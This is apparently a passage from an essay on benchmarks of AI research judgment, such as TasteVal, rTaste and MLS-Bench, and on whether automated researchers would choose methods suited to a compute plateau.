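Predicting one result is easier than deciding how to spend a budget. In each of the 19 tasks in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, AI agents started from one NanoGPT record and tried to match the next. Without hints, they recovered less than 20% of the improvement people had made. The best model recovered about 40% with a pseudocode description of the change, and 46% with fuller hints. These were early 2025 models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and the tasks with hints test coding more than judgment.

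In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to separate the two skills. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments on one H100, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. The eight tasks include choosing training data and pre-training a language model. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared each model with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less chip time than the experts to reach the same score (95% interval: 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, needed over 30 times more.

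This is impressive evidence of judgment on a small budget, but the tasks have quick, clear feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although the sample was too small to be sure. The models were also worse than people at telling real improvements from chance. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. That weakness would matter more in a plateau, when developers need to find small gains.

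Two other tests are less encouraging:

- Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models propose and rank 415 small experiments based on seven new papers, and a separate agent then attempted all of them. The models' first choices were not shown to be better than the experiments they had simply written down first. Each experiment had at most 45 minutes on one GPU.
- *MLS-Bench* (2026) gave five agents a limited amount of compute to divide among experiments at different scales. Performance generally fell compared with simpler arrangements. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget. Claude Opus 4.6 spent heavily and still did worse. Both models scored far below the experts on TasteVal, so newer ones might manage better.

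None of these tests has a system learn from evidence produced under one rate of compute growth and then make choices under another, though some come close. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the ranking of models barely changed when they counted only the first five hours of each run, but the models had planned for 40 hours. Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLLMResearch*, train agents to use low-compute experiments to choose settings for high-compute ones. The predictor in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) receives the training budget with each question, and *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asks models to forecast a run's loss from its early progress. These studies concern the compute for a single run, not how much a laboratory will have in three years.

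A direct test would use pairs of methods whose ranking changes with scale. A system would choose one method for a laboratory with fast-growing compute and one for a laboratory with fixed compute, and researchers would score both choices against measured results. If the system chose the faster-scaling method for both laboratories, it would have learned to prefer such methods without learning that the preference depends on compute growth. The test should describe the methods without plotting their scaling curves, or the system could calculate the answer from the curves.

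### Whether the errors would correct themselves

Sutton states the condition in his essay, so a careful reader, or a model trained on it, could apply the lesson correctly. The Muon case suggests that language models can do this when a prompt describes the relevant condition. However, descriptions of research problems rarely include how fast compute will grow, and Sutton's condition covers only the choice between general methods and human knowledge, not when to pursue a 1.2-fold gain or stop waiting for hardware. A laboratory would have to include its own compute forecast when it asks either people or AI systems these questions.

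New experiments can also correct old beliefs, sometimes quickly. In one setting studied by Wang and colleagues, the weakest of 13 language models ranked changes better with records from that setting than the strongest did without them. A few hundred results from the new conditions could therefore help more than a better researcher. But the 480 results in that setting took 8,572 H100-hours, or about 18 hours each, with models of only 100 million parameters. Repeating them with a thousand times the compute, enough for models of about 3 billion parameters, would take 8.6 million hours, three times the chip time DeepSeek reported for training V3. A plateau restricts the compute for such experiments, so beliefs about large models are harder to correct than beliefs about small ones. A laboratory also has to test ideas its old rules reject to find out whether the rules have stopped working.

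Automated researchers could retest discarded ideas at little labor cost. An average TasteVal run cost $282 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. Chip time accounted for at most $100 of either total, or about 1% of the human's cost and 35% of the model's. As labor becomes cheaper, compute becomes the main expense, and the compute for a retest at frontier scale would cost far more than $100. *AIRA_2* (2026) already lists the rate at which agents can run experiments as one of three main limits on their performance.

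Most discarded ideas will also fail when retried. *FML-bench* (2026) found that an automated research program called Autoresearch did well on tasks where small changes often helped, but stalled on tasks where most changes failed. More reasoning may not solve this. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found that on harder tasks, it mostly refined an agent's initial strategy instead of leading to a better one.

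Predicting how well ideas will work can reduce the number of retests. Under a simple statistical model used by Bansal and colleagues, the idea that Claude Opus 5.5 ranks highest yields on average about 70% of the gain of the best available idea. But a predictor that learned to rank ideas while compute was growing may give low ranks to the ideas that a plateau has made useful. Testing a random sample of the rejected ideas would guard against this, but with fixed compute it would leave fewer chips for ideas that look better.
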